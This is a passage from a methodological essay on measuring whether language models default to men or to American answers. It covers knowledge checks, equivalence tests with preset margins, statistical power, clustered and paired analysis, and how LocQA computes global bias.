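Here H is 0.95 and F is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which have z-scores of about 1.645 and −0.674. So d′ is 1.645 + 0.674, or about 2.32, and c is about −0.49. An unbiased threshold has c = 0, and a negative c means it takes less evidence for the model to answer "man" than "woman". If the threshold moved to the midpoint and d′ stayed at 2.32, the model would be right for about 88% of each group, so on this account the 20-point gap comes entirely from the threshold.

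That is a strong conclusion to draw from two numbers, and it depends on the theory. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of eyesight in mice, describes a rival account, high-threshold theory, which treats bias as random guessing. Its correction uses the same formula as the correction for guessing above. Applied to the medallists, the theory allows at least two readings. The model may recognise 70% of each group and answer "man" for five-sixths of the rest, or it may recognise 90% of the men and 50% of the women and guess evenly about the rest. Both give scores of 0.95 for the men and 0.75 for the women, so the same scores fit equal knowledge with a skewed default and unequal knowledge with a balanced one.

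More data can separate the two readings. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether people or AI had written a text. It tried to shift the models' threshold, without changing what they could detect, by swapping the order of the answer options and by telling them that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts came from AI. An evaluator could likewise tell the model what share of the medallists are women. If the model recognises 70% of each group, making it guess "woman" more often should raise its accuracy on women by as much as it lowers its accuracy on men. If it recognises 90% of the men and 50% of the women, its accuracy on women should move five times as far, because it has to guess for 50% of the women but only 10% of the men.

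A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so researchers first adjust extreme rates slightly. A common method adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which turns 100 out of 100 into 100.5 out of 101. The simple formulas for d′ and c also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for both groups. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this was false for every model it tested, so d′ and c are approximations, and the evaluator should report the two raw accuracies beside them.

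In a knowledge check, it is usually better to name the group in the question and ask for something else, as in "Who won the women's event in 2012?" A tendency to answer "man" then can't directly produce the right or wrong name.

### Refusals, extreme scores and thinking

Models sometimes decline to answer or say that they don't know, and the evaluator has to decide how to score these replies. Afolabi and colleagues marked refusals wrong. Calderon and colleagues excluded non-answers, unverifiable replies and partly correct replies from the calculation, and found that such replies made up less than 5% of the total.

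If the model refuses more often about one group, the decision to count refusals as errors or leave them out can reverse the result. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right about men and 20 wrong, while for women it gets 70 right and 10 wrong and refuses 20. Its accuracy for men is 80% either way, but its accuracy for women is 70% if refusals count as errors and 88% if they are left out. A refusal can mean that the model lacks the fact, or that it has the fact but avoids the subject, so neither method gives a true measure of its knowledge.

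Tests on people have the same problem. In *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, a study of questionnaires about autism, the average score on one questionnaire was 54% when "don't know" and skipped questions counted as wrong, and 60% when the researchers filled them in at random. People who guess therefore have an advantage over people who admit they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that marking answers only as right or wrong also encourages models to guess, since declining to answer can never score better. The safest course is to report right, wrong and refused answers separately for each group, then repeat the refused questions with an instruction to give a best guess.

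Scores near the top or bottom of the scale also make gaps hard to see. A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to do better on one group, as with Mistral Large's average F1 of 0.97 on the Olympic questions. Comparing raw gains can mislead for the same reason. Althoubi reports that taking the most common of eight answers instead of a single answer raised accuracy by 1.1 points for models that reasoned and 3.5 points for models that did not. But the reasoning models were already close to 100%, and as a share of the improvement still available, the gains were nearly equal, at 25.0% and 24.9%.

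Afolabi and colleagues found that switching the question from English to Yorùbá, a Nigerian language, lowered accuracy by 9 points on Nigerian facts, where it was already low, but by 22 to 24 points on British and American ones. They reason that accuracy drops more where the model has more knowledge to lose. In proportion, accuracy fell by about 45% for all three countries, which supports this. An evaluator who looked only at points would think the switch hurt answers about Nigeria least.

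A trial run can fix both problems. Before the main test, the evaluator should find harder pairs if either group scores above about 95%, or easier pairs if either scores close to the guessing rate. They should choose the new pairs by their difficulty for both groups combined, because choosing them by whether they show a gap would decide the result in advance.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to let the model think before answering, which can change the size of a gap. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3, so the gap between them fell from 21.3 points to 12.5. If the model could think during the knowledge check but not during the open questions, some facts would count as known even though the model could not recall them when answering the open questions. Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models can recall 10 to 20%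 of facts only with thinking. Both sets of questions should use the same setting that users will have. If users will have both settings, the evaluator should run the whole test once with each.

### When a model is even-handed because it fails everywhere

A model that knows nothing about either group has no knowledge gap. It might answer 3% of questions correctly for men and 3% for women. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) calls the general problem "vacuous neutrality", in which a model shows little measured bias because it lacks the competence to do better than guess, abstain or always pick the same option.

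One study tested nine small models, with 0.5 to 5 billion parameters, mainly on the BBQ benchmark. Each BBQ question describes two people and asks which of them fits a description. For example, a question might describe a slim patient and an overweight patient and ask which has had unhealthy habits. The model can choose either person or "unknown". In the ambiguous version, the text gives no clue, so "unknown" is correct. The other version includes text that makes the answer clear.

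The evaluation has four stages, which measure first bias, then whether the model answers correctly, then how it handles ambiguity, and finally whether it favours a position such as option A. All nine models passed the first stage, with bias scores within about 15 points of zero on a scale from −100 to +100. The Qwen2.5 models were closest to zero, but at the second stage their F1 score was only about 16% on the ambiguous questions and little higher when the text contained the answer.

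This can happen because BBQ also asks the opposite question, which patient has had healthy habits. A model that always picks the overweight patient gives the stereotyped answer to one question and the opposite of the stereotype to the other, so the two answers cancel out and its bias score is zero. Qwen2.5-3B came close to this on questions about disability, where it chose the person from the stereotyped group about 154 times as often as the other person.

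A competent model can also have a low bias score. Phi-3.5-Mini, which is similar in size, showed little bias and scored above 90% on the ambiguous questions. The first stage can't distinguish competent models from incompetent ones when both have low bias scores, which is why Manduru and Domeniconi argue against judging fairness on bias scores alone. Their evidence comes from small models and American social categories, so it does not show how common the problem is among larger models. Larger models can still be weak on particular facts. None of the eight models that Afolabi and colleagues tested got more than 31% of the Nigerian statistics right, and a comparison between two Nigerian states on similar questions might find equal scores because the models had almost no information about either.

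A knowledge check therefore needs a minimum score as well as a comparison between groups. Before seeing any answers, the evaluator can require that accuracy for each group, corrected for guessing, exceed a level such as 50%. If accuracy falls short for both groups, the model lacks knowledge about both. A lopsided answer to an open question might then be a guess, and equal accuracy would give no reason to think the model knew the other group's answer.

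## Testing whether accuracy is really equal

The two accuracies will usually differ by a few points, and the evaluator has to decide whether to treat them as equal. Some of the difference may be luck, because the questions are only a sample of those the evaluator could have asked. If the difference isn't statistically significant, that doesn't show there is no difference, although many researchers report it that way.

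A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a difference. A larger p-value can mean that there is no difference worth noticing, or that the evaluator asked too few questions to find one. If a model gets 9 of 10 questions right about men and 6 of 10 about women, the p-value is about 0.30, so the gap of 30 percentage points is not significant. An evaluator who treated such a result as evidence of equal accuracy could make almost any model pass by asking very few questions.

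Reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature, according to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, examined 108 articles in a psychology journal that used the words "no effect" and found that almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result. Biester's conclusion that the models know men's and women's Olympic events about equally well has the same weakness.

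### Showing that a difference is small

No test can show that two accuracies are exactly equal, because a difference too small for the data to reveal always remains possible. What an evaluator can show is that the difference is smaller than some amount that matters. This is an equivalence test, and the amount is the equivalence margin. Lakens traces the method to drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The usual version, two one-sided tests, has three steps:

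1. Choose the margin before seeing any answers, for example 5 percentage points.
2. Calculate the difference in accuracy and a 90% confidence interval around it, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

The interval is 90% rather than the more familiar 95% because the procedure combines two tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One checks whether the data rule out a lead of 5 points or more for the men's questions, and the other checks the same for the women's questions. A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, so it fits inside the margin exactly when both tests succeed.

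The procedure assumes that accuracy differs until the data show otherwise, whereas an ordinary significance test assumes that it is equal. With few questions, the interval is wide, so the evaluator can't claim equality. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses an equivalence test as its pass rule for this reason. Under an ordinary significance test, an unfair pricing model could pass an audit because the dataset was small, and a model with a trivial disparity would fail because the dataset was huge.

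Suppose an evaluator asks a model about 200 matched pairs of races and gets these results:

| | Women's winner right | Women's winner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Men's winner right | 150 | 20 |
| Men's winner wrong | 10 | 20 |

The model is right about 170 of the men's races (85%) and 160 of the women's (80%), a difference of 5 points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary from one sample of races to another, depends mainly on the 30 pairs where the model got only one race right:

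standard error = √(20 + 10 − (20 − 10)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.027

The 90% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.5 to 9.5 points. It extends well past 5, so the evaluator can't claim equality within 5 points. They can't claim a difference either, because McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired data, gives a p-value of about 0.10. The 90% interval does exclude zero, but the usual 5% threshold for a difference corresponds to the 95% interval, which runs from about −0.3 to 10.3. The evaluator should report the result as inconclusive.

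Inconclusive results are common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,398 published comparisons between a language model and a version of it compressed to use fewer computing resources. In 69% of them, the data were not enough to show either that accuracy differed or that it was equal to within 2 points.

A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found a significant difference between the two languages for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, and all four models also passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10, so by that standard the differences were too small to matter.

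### Choosing the margin

The margin can decide the result. If the evaluator with 200 pairs had chosen a margin of 10 points instead of 5, the same answers would have shown equality, because the interval ends at 9.5. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs and found five equivalent at the strictest margin and all ten equivalent at a margin 1.5 times as large. An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the interval can therefore often get whichever answer they want. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

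In some fields, regulators set the margin for equivalence. Tomek and colleagues give the example of drug testing, where two drugs count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 to 1.25. An evaluator running a knowledge check usually has to justify a margin based on the check's purpose, which is to find out whether a knowledge gap could explain a lopsided default.

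Suppose a language model is not skewed toward men or women. When it can name both winners of a race, it gives each equally often, and when it can name only one, it gives that one. In the 200 pairs above, it would give the men's winner 75 + 20 = 95 times and the women's 75 + 10 = 85 times. The men's lead is 10 answers out of 200, or 5 points, the same as the difference in accuracy. The two are equal whatever numbers are in the table, so under these assumptions a knowledge gap can explain only a lead of its own size.

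If the model gives the men's winner in answer to 80 of 100 open questions and the women's in answer to 20, the men's winner leads by 60 points. A knowledge gap of less than 5 points could explain at most a twelfth of that lead, so a 5-point margin is strict enough. The Olympic leans were much smaller, between about 0.09 and 0.18 on a roughly comparable scale from −1 to +1. A gap of 0.05 could explain more than half of the smallest lean, so an evaluator studying leans of that size would want a margin closer to 0.02.

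*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its margin in a similar way. It allowed differences of up to 5 points among eight similar models because the gap between them and another tier of models was 30 to 48 points. It also repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers who disagree with the 5-point margin can see whether the choice matters.

An equivalence test can't rule out an effect unless its margin is smaller than that effect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, found two conditions equivalent within 5 points, but the rival explanation it was meant to exclude predicted an effect of 5 points or more. The paper notes that its result is compatible with an effect at that threshold.

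Other justifications are weaker. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. That shows the margin is small compared with the variation in individual scores, but not that a difference of that size is harmless, since a gap far smaller than the variation between questions can still affect thousands of answers.

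Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing a margin should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is sensible for psychologists who can recruit only a limited number of participants, and it makes the limits of a small study obvious. In a knowledge check, however, it would give smaller tests wider margins. With 169 events per group, as in the Olympic data, the margin could be about 11 points, which is as large as some of the leans the check is meant to help explain.

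### Choosing a test of difference

An evaluator will usually also want a significance test, because failing to show that accuracy is equal doesn't show that it differs. The right test depends on whether the questions are in matched pairs and whether scores can fall between right and wrong.

| | Each answer is right or wrong | Answers can be partly right, as with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each group | Two-proportion test | Permutation test that shuffles the group labels across all questions |
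| Matched pairs | McNemar's test | Permutation test that swaps the labels only within each pair |

McNemar's test uses only the pairs where the model got one question right and the other wrong. The example has 30 of these. If the model knew both groups equally well, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour the men as the women. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, would then be about 0.10. For a split of 21 to 9 it would be about 0.04, so a change in one race would have made the result significant.

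Real data can be far less ambiguous. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had models rewrite 1,923 news articles both as summaries and as stories, then checked whether each version distorted who was responsible for what happened. For 661 articles, only one version was distorted, the story in 587 cases and the summary in 74. A split that uneven would almost never occur by chance if the two formats were equally prone to this distortion.

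A two-proportion test on the 200 pairs ignores the pairing and treats the results as 400 unrelated answers. Its p-value is about 0.19, and the 90% interval widens to about −1.2 to 11.2 points. The paired analysis is more precise because a race that is obscure for men is often obscure for women too, and comparing the two within a pair removes that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows this for two models that answer the same questions, and the formula carries over to one model that answers matched questions about two groups:

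standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two accuracies, and r is the correlation between the scores within pairs. In the example, r is about 0.5. If r were zero, pairing would not make the estimated difference in accuracy more precise.

A permutation test doesn't assume that scores follow a particular distribution, so it suits F1. It keeps the benefit of matching only if labels are swapped within pairs rather than shuffled across all questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, swapping within pairs gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar's test. Biester does not state whether her permutation test kept the pairs together. If it didn't, it was less able to detect a knowledge gap than a paired test on the same data would have been.

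Paired analysis is possible only if the evaluator records which answers belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* had results on 5,000 problems under each condition but had not linked them across conditions, so its equivalence test had to compare averages from three runs.

The evaluator should also report how many pairs favoured each group, because a small difference can hide many disagreements in opposite directions. In Singh's full collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 had the same accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. A knowledge check on 200 races could likewise find 40 where the model knows only the men's winner and 40 where it knows only the women's. The difference in accuracy would be zero, but the 90% interval would be plus or minus 7.4 points, too wide for the evaluator to claim equality within 5.

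### What the Olympic knowledge check could have shown

Calculating intervals for Biester's differences in average F1 requires the standard deviation of the scores across events. She does not report it, so the figures here use an assumed value of 0.35, which is plausible for a model that gets some events completely right and others mostly wrong.

If the analysis ignores pairing, the standard error is 0.35 × √(2/169) ≈ 0.038, and the 90% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 0.063. That is wider than a margin of 0.05, so even an observed difference of exactly zero could not have shown equality. If a model's accuracy really were 0.05 higher on the men's events, a significance test with this much data would detect the difference only about 26% of the time, so a non-significant result was likely whether or not the gap existed.

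Scores vary less for a model that gets nearly everything right. GPT-4o averaged 0.94, and if most of its errors were a single wrong country, a standard deviation of about 0.15 is reasonable. The interval then shrinks to plus or minus 0.027, and any observed difference smaller than about 0.023 would show that accuracy is equal to within 0.05. The next table applies these two assumed values to Biester's published differences, where a positive number means the model was more accurate on the men's events.

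| Model | Observed difference | Assumed standard deviation | 90% interval | Equal within 0.05? | Men's lead of 0.05 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.35 | −0.06 to 0.06 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.05 | 0.35 | −0.11 to 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.03 | 0.35 | −0.09 to 0.03 | No | Yes |
| Mistral Nemo | −0.02 | 0.35 | −0.08 to 0.04 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o | −0.01 | 0.15 | −0.04 to 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
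| Mistral Large | 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Yes | Yes |

On these assumptions, only the two strongest models pass the equivalence test. Biester's statement that the models have approximately equal knowledge may be true of the other four, but her results do not establish it.

Biester's main argument, that models favour men's results for some reason other than knowing them better, doesn't require equal accuracy, however. If a model knew the women's events better and still answered with the men's, that would strengthen her case. She therefore only needs to rule out substantially higher accuracy on the men's events, which takes one of the two one-sided tests. Lakens allows for this version, and five of the six models in the table pass it. GPT-4o-mini does not, so its lean towards men on open questions is harder to separate from a possible knowledge gap. Evaluators who plan to use the one-sided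 version should commit to it before seeing the data, which Biester did not do. Anyone can replace the assumed standard deviations with real ones from her published annotations.

### How many questions are enough

Power is the probability that a test will succeed when the claim it is meant to support is true. For an equivalence test with 80% power, when the true difference is zero, Lakens gives a formula that amounts to

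n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × SD² / margin²

for each group. With a standard deviation of 0.35 and a margin of 0.05, n is about 840 events per group, five times what Biester had. If the questions are in matched pairs and the scores within pairs correlate at 0.5, about 420 pairs are enough. With her 169 pairs and the same correlation, power would be only about 17%. The number of questions grows with the square of the precision required, so a margin of 0.025 needs four times as many as a margin of 0.05.

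The 200-pair test in the example has low power. If the model gets exactly one of the two questions right in 30 pairs, the interval fits within 5 points only if those pairs split evenly, 15 to 15. A model with equal knowledge would produce that split only about one time in seven. Reaching 80% power at the same rate of disagreement would take about 514 pairs.

Singh's tables give sample sizes that are too small for paired equivalence tests. His formula uses 0.842 where Lakens's uses 1.282. The smaller number would be correct if the test could fail in only one direction, but a claim of equality can fail because either group appears to be ahead. At a true difference of zero, Singh's sample sizes give about 60% power rather than the 80% he intends. For the Olympic design, his formula gives about 606 events per group instead of 840.

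All these calculations use the normal approximation, which improves with more questions. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations with known true accuracy. The 95% intervals based on 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, which means they were too narrow and would make it too easy to conclude that accuracy is equal.

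The normal formula is least reliable when a small test produces perfect scores. If a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly for men and 20 of 20 for women, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would appear to prove equality at any margin. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals instead, which initially treat every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then update on the answers. Here, their method gives a 90% interval of about 10 points either way, so the evaluator could not claim equality within 5 points.

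They also warn that normal intervals don't apply directly to F1, but they mean a single F1 score calculated from the pooled counts for a whole test. Biester calculated F1 for each event and averaged the results, and ordinary methods work for averages if there are enough events.

### Repeated and related questions

An evaluator who needs 840 events and has 169 might think of asking about each event five times, which gives 845 answers. These are not 845 independent pieces of evidence. If the model doesn't know who won the women's coxed eights in 2012, it will probably be wrong all five times. Answers that tend to be right or wrong together form a cluster, and a common formula for how many independent answers they are worth is

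effective number = (clusters × answers per cluster) / (1 + (answers per cluster − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.8 between repeated answers, the 845 answers carry as much information as 845 / 4.2, or about 201, independent ones. Asking five times as many questions therefore gave the evaluator about a fifth more information.

Asking each question several times is still useful when the model's answers vary a lot, because averaging the answers reduces the effect of that randomness. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times halves it. No amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. To use repeated answers correctly,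 the evaluator averages them into one score per question and then analyses those scores.

Miller advises against removing randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, unless users will have the same setting. In his example, a question the model would answer correctly 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question at 40% becomes one it always gets wrong. This triples the variance between questions.

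Different questions can also form clusters. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times larger after he accounted for questions sharing a passage. The test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. In a knowledge check, results may be correlated for facts from the same source, sport or year, as with the Nigerian statistics that came mostly from one survey report. Suppose the differences between men's and women's scores in the Olympic data correlate at just 0.1 within a sport, and each sport has about ten pairs. The 169 pairs would then be about as precise as 89 independent pairs, and the 90% interval would be too wide to show equality within 0.05, even with pairing.

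AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) had to deal with both kinds of repetition in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*. They asked four models to react to news headlines while playing 12 people who differed in race, gender and age, such as a 25-year-old Black man, and recorded emotions such as anger and fear. They ran each prompt six times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and combined the six ratings into one observation if at least four agreed.

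Each headline still appeared 12 times, once for each persona. In each condition, a comparison between Black and White personas therefore had up to 1,200 ratings for each race but only 300 headlines. The researchers first ran chi-square tests, which compare counts between groups and treat every rating as independent. They call these tests exploratory because the tests ignore the repeated headlines. For their main results they used a cluster bootstrap, which draws 300 headlines at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the ratings of each headline it draws. They recalculated the results for 1,000 such samples and used the spread to get confidence intervals. Black personas got more negative emotions than White ones in 82 of the 84 significant comparisons.

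Ignoring clusters can also make results look less precise than they are. Because every headline appeared with both Black and White personas, a gloomy headline lowered the ratings of both, and much of its effect cancelled out in the comparison. A test that treats the ratings as independent doesn't account for this cancellation, just as the two-proportion test didn't account for pairing. The bootstrap does, because it keeps each headline's ratings for every persona together. An evaluator can do the same in a knowledge check by resampling whole sports or whole Games, with the men's and women's events kept together, and checking whether the 90% interval still fits within the margin.

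### Correcting for many comparisons

An evaluator who tests several models, topics or groups has to correct for chance results, as Biester did for her 18 tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

Correcting for multiple tests protects against false claims of difference, but it also makes a finding of "no significant difference" more likely. Suppose an evaluator checks knowledge in ten sports, with 200 pairs in each, and in one sport the model knows only the men's winner in 22 pairs and only the women's in 8. The gap is 7 points and the p-value is about 0.016, which is significant for a single test. With ten tests, the threshold falls to 0.005 and the same gap is no longer significant. An evaluator who reads that result as equal knowledge will judge the model fairer because of the correction, even though its answers are the same.

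The false discovery rate correction that Biester used is milder, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. About half of her 18 tests were significant, so a knowledge gap would have needed a p-value below about 0.03, instead of 0.05, to count as significant. Under the assumptions used above, that lowers the chance of finding a real gap of 0.05 from about 26% to about 19%. The correction was right for her claims that models lean towards men, because those are claims of difference, but it weakened the test's already limited protection against wrongly concluding that knowledge is equal.

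AlDahoul and colleagues avoid this mistake. They write that a non-significant result means only that they detected no disparity, and that showing parity would require an equivalence test with a margin set in advance.

When the claim is equality, the evaluator should correct the equivalence tests instead. *NOLLI* did this for 12 models, and all 12 still passed. A Bonferroni correction for ten sports makes equality harder to claim, because each sport's 99% interval, rather than its 90% interval, must fall within the margin. The evaluator needs the correction when planning to report whichever sports pass, since one might pass by luck, but not when claiming that knowledge is equal in all ten, since every sport must then pass and one lucky result isn't enough.

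## Measuring which group the model assumes

After the knowledge check, the evaluator asks the questions again without naming the group. In the earlier example of 200 matched pairs, the model knew both winners in 150. Those 150 pairs give the cleanest measure of the default, because in the other 50 the model's answer could be due to a gap in its knowledge. The result for all 200 is still worth reporting, since users ask about races whether or not the model knows both winners.

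### Removing the group and repeating the question

The evaluator should delete the word that names the group and keep the rest of the wording. Sometimes the remaining words still reveal the group. For example, only men run the 110 metres hurdles at the Olympics, and the usual Spanish word for "winner" is masculine. An earlier question about a women's race can also influence the next answer, so the evaluator should ask each question in a new conversation.

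Mor-Lan and colleagues wrote LocQA, the set of everyday questions that models often answered with American facts, in 12 languages. To keep the wording from suggesting which country was meant, they told their translators to avoid phrases such as "your country" and to choose general words. In Hebrew, for example, they had to use the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" means the Israeli one. Mor-Lan and colleagues deliberately left the language of the question as the only clue to the country.

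Asking each question several times shows how firm the default is. If a model gives the men's winner in 60% of its answers, it may always give the men's winner for 60% of the races, or it may give the men's winner of every race six times out of ten. In the second case, a user who asks again has a fair chance of getting the women's winner. Ten answers per race would be enough to distinguish the two cases, but LocQA uses only one. As in the knowledge check, the evaluator should average repeated answers into one score per question before running any statistical tests.

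### Coding the answers

Answers to an open question fall into six categories. Suppose the 150 answers divide like this:

| What the answer does | Answers |
|---|---|
| Gives only the men's winner | 60 |
| Gives only the women's winner | 20 |
| Gives both | 40 |
| Asks which event the user means | 15 |
| Refuses, or says the model doesn't know | 5 |
| Is unclear | 10 |

The evaluator can turn these counts into a score from −1 to +1 in several ways, with positive numbers meaning a lean towards men:

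| Counting rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Use all the answers, and count everything except one-group answers as zero | (60 − 20) / 150 | 0.27 |
| Use only answers that name a winner | (60 − 20) / 120 | 0.33 |
| Use only answers that give one group | (60 − 20) / 80 | 0.50 |
| Give answers with both winners to whichever comes first (men in 36, women in 4) | (96 − 24) / 120 | 0.60 |

All four scores are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.27 measures how lopsided the answers are overall, and the 0.50 which way the model leans when it picks one group. A model that asked for clarification 140 times and gave the men's winner the other ten times would score 0.07 on the first rule and 1.00 on the third. The evaluator should therefore choose a rule before seeing the answers and publish all six counts, so that readers can apply a different one.

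A model that often refuses to choose between groups can still favor one when it does answer, although evaluators sometimes treat refusals as a sign of fairness. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) made ten models choose between two groups, then repeated the test with a third option, "Prefer not to answer". One task asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made a toxic statement. Qwen3.5-27B took the third option 84% of the time, but its lean in the remaining answers grew from 45 to 63 percentage points.

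In Marcuzzi and colleagues' results for gender, the third option changed a model's lean by at least 5 points in 23 of 50 comparisons, which doesn't support their conclusion that it rarely changes the lean by more than 5 points. On BBQ, the benchmark of questions about two people, the lean shrank by more than 5 points for nine of the ten models. A high refusal rate can therefore go with a larger or smaller lean, so the evaluator has to report both the refusal rate and the lean.

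Coders also can't rely on a model's own account of its choice. Marcuzzi and colleagues told the models to answer at random, and most of them kept a clear lean. On the toxic statements, Llama 3.1 70B's lean was 95 points without the instruction and 92 with it. If a model writes that it is picking at random and then gives the men's winner, the answer still counts as a men's answer.

Coders can apply their own defaults to unclear answers. If they assume that an unfamiliar athlete is a man, they will code all ten unclear answers above as men, and the first score will rise from 0.27 to 0.33. A language model used as a coder can introduce the same error, because it may share the default that the evaluator is trying to measure. Mor-Lan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader, checked 80 of its judgments by hand, and agreed with 92%. That leaves only about six disagreements, too few to show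 whether the grader's errors favoured one country.

A second round of grading, with GPT-5-mini, produced global bias scores that had a correlation of 0.99 with the first set, so the two graders placed the models in almost the same order. The high correlation doesn't rule out a lean that both graders share, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. A safer check is to have people code a sample with equal numbers of answers about each group, then count the grader's errors in each direction.

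### Testing whether the lean could be chance

The usual test for a default is the binomial test that Biester used, which treats each one-group answer as a coin toss.

The net score alone is not enough to run this test, because splits with the same lead can have very different p-values. These are two of the ways GPT-4o could have reached its lead of about 19 men-only answers on the Olympic questions:

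| Men only | Women only | Both | Net score | Men's share of one-group answers (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 114 | 0.13 | 81% (63 to 93%) | 0.001 |
| 70 | 51 | 24 | 0.13 | 58% (49 to 67%) | 0.10 |

In the first row, the model nearly always gives both results, but leans heavily towards men when it gives only one. In the second, it usually gives only one, and its lean could be due to chance. A user would be much more likely to miss the women's result in the second case, although the evidence of a lean is weaker. The evaluator should therefore report the counts next to the p-value.

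The binomial test can use a reference other than 50%. If 70% of users in the reference distribution who leave out the gender mean the men's event, then 70% is the figure to test against. The men's share of the 70 to 51 split is significantly below that (p < 0.01), so the same answers would now show a lean towards women. The test can't determine which reference is right.

### How LocQA measures a default country

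With two groups, the evaluator can compare two counts. Comparing countries is harder because there are many of them and they often share an answer. LocQA has a method for both problems.

The dataset contains 44 questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "What is the shape of a stop sign?" Sixteen bilingual annotators translated them into 12 languages and looked up the answers for each country with at least a million native speakers of the language. A second annotator checked every translation and answer. The result covers 49 combinations of language and country, which Mor-Lan and colleagues call locales, and has 44 × 49 = 2,156 question-and-answer pairs. Spanish has 20 locales, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The questions don't name a country, so a model needs to answer only 44 questions in each of 12 languages, or 528 in all. The 32 models tested included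 GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

The measure of global bias is

global bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers.

The observed share is the proportion of a model's answers that include the US answer, alone or in a list. The expected share is the proportion of the language's locales where the US answer is also correct. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated the difference between the two shares for each of the 11 non-English languages, then averaged the results so that Spanish would not dominate.

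If two of the three countries where a language is spoken use the emergency number 911, as the United States does, and the third uses 112, the expected share of 911 answers is 2/3. A model that picked one of the three countries at random and answered for it would say 911 two thirds of the time, so its global bias would be zero. A model that always said 911 would have a global bias of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

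But a model that always gave both numbers, and said which country uses which, would also score 1/3, because its answers always include 911. The expected share is based on one country per answer, so longer lists can raise the score even when every item is correct and useful. A positive score therefore means that the US answer appears more often than it would if the model chose a single country at random, which can happen even if the model didn't assume the user was American.

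The average global bias across the 32 models was 0.24, the difference between the observed 50% and the expected 26%. Falcon 3 scored about zero and Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.42.

Responses that don't give a definite answer lower these scores. In 18.2% of responses, the grader found neither a correct local answer nor the US one because the model had refused, gone off topic or named nothing definite. The rate ranged from 5% to 51% across models. These responses can't contain the US answer, so a model that often avoids answering looks less biased. Excluding them would raise the US share from 50% to roughly 61%. Mor-Lan and colleagues recalculated the scores without them and found a similar ranking of models (rank correlation 0.81). That supports the overall finding, although some models must have changed places.

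Answer overlap also affects comparisons between topics. When many countries share the US answer, the expected share is high, which lowers the maximum possible score. The last column below shows each topic's score divided by that maximum, in the same way as the correction for guessing.

| Topic | Observed US share | Expected US share | Global bias | Share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 34% |
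| Language | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 43% |
| Holidays and calendar | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 37% |
| Leisure and culture | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 10% |
| Law | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 11% |

Questions about the state and the country show the strongest lean towards the US by the original measure, but questions about language show the strongest lean after the adjustment. The low figures for law and for leisure and culture are less certain because LocQA has only three questions on each.

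### What the American answers looked like

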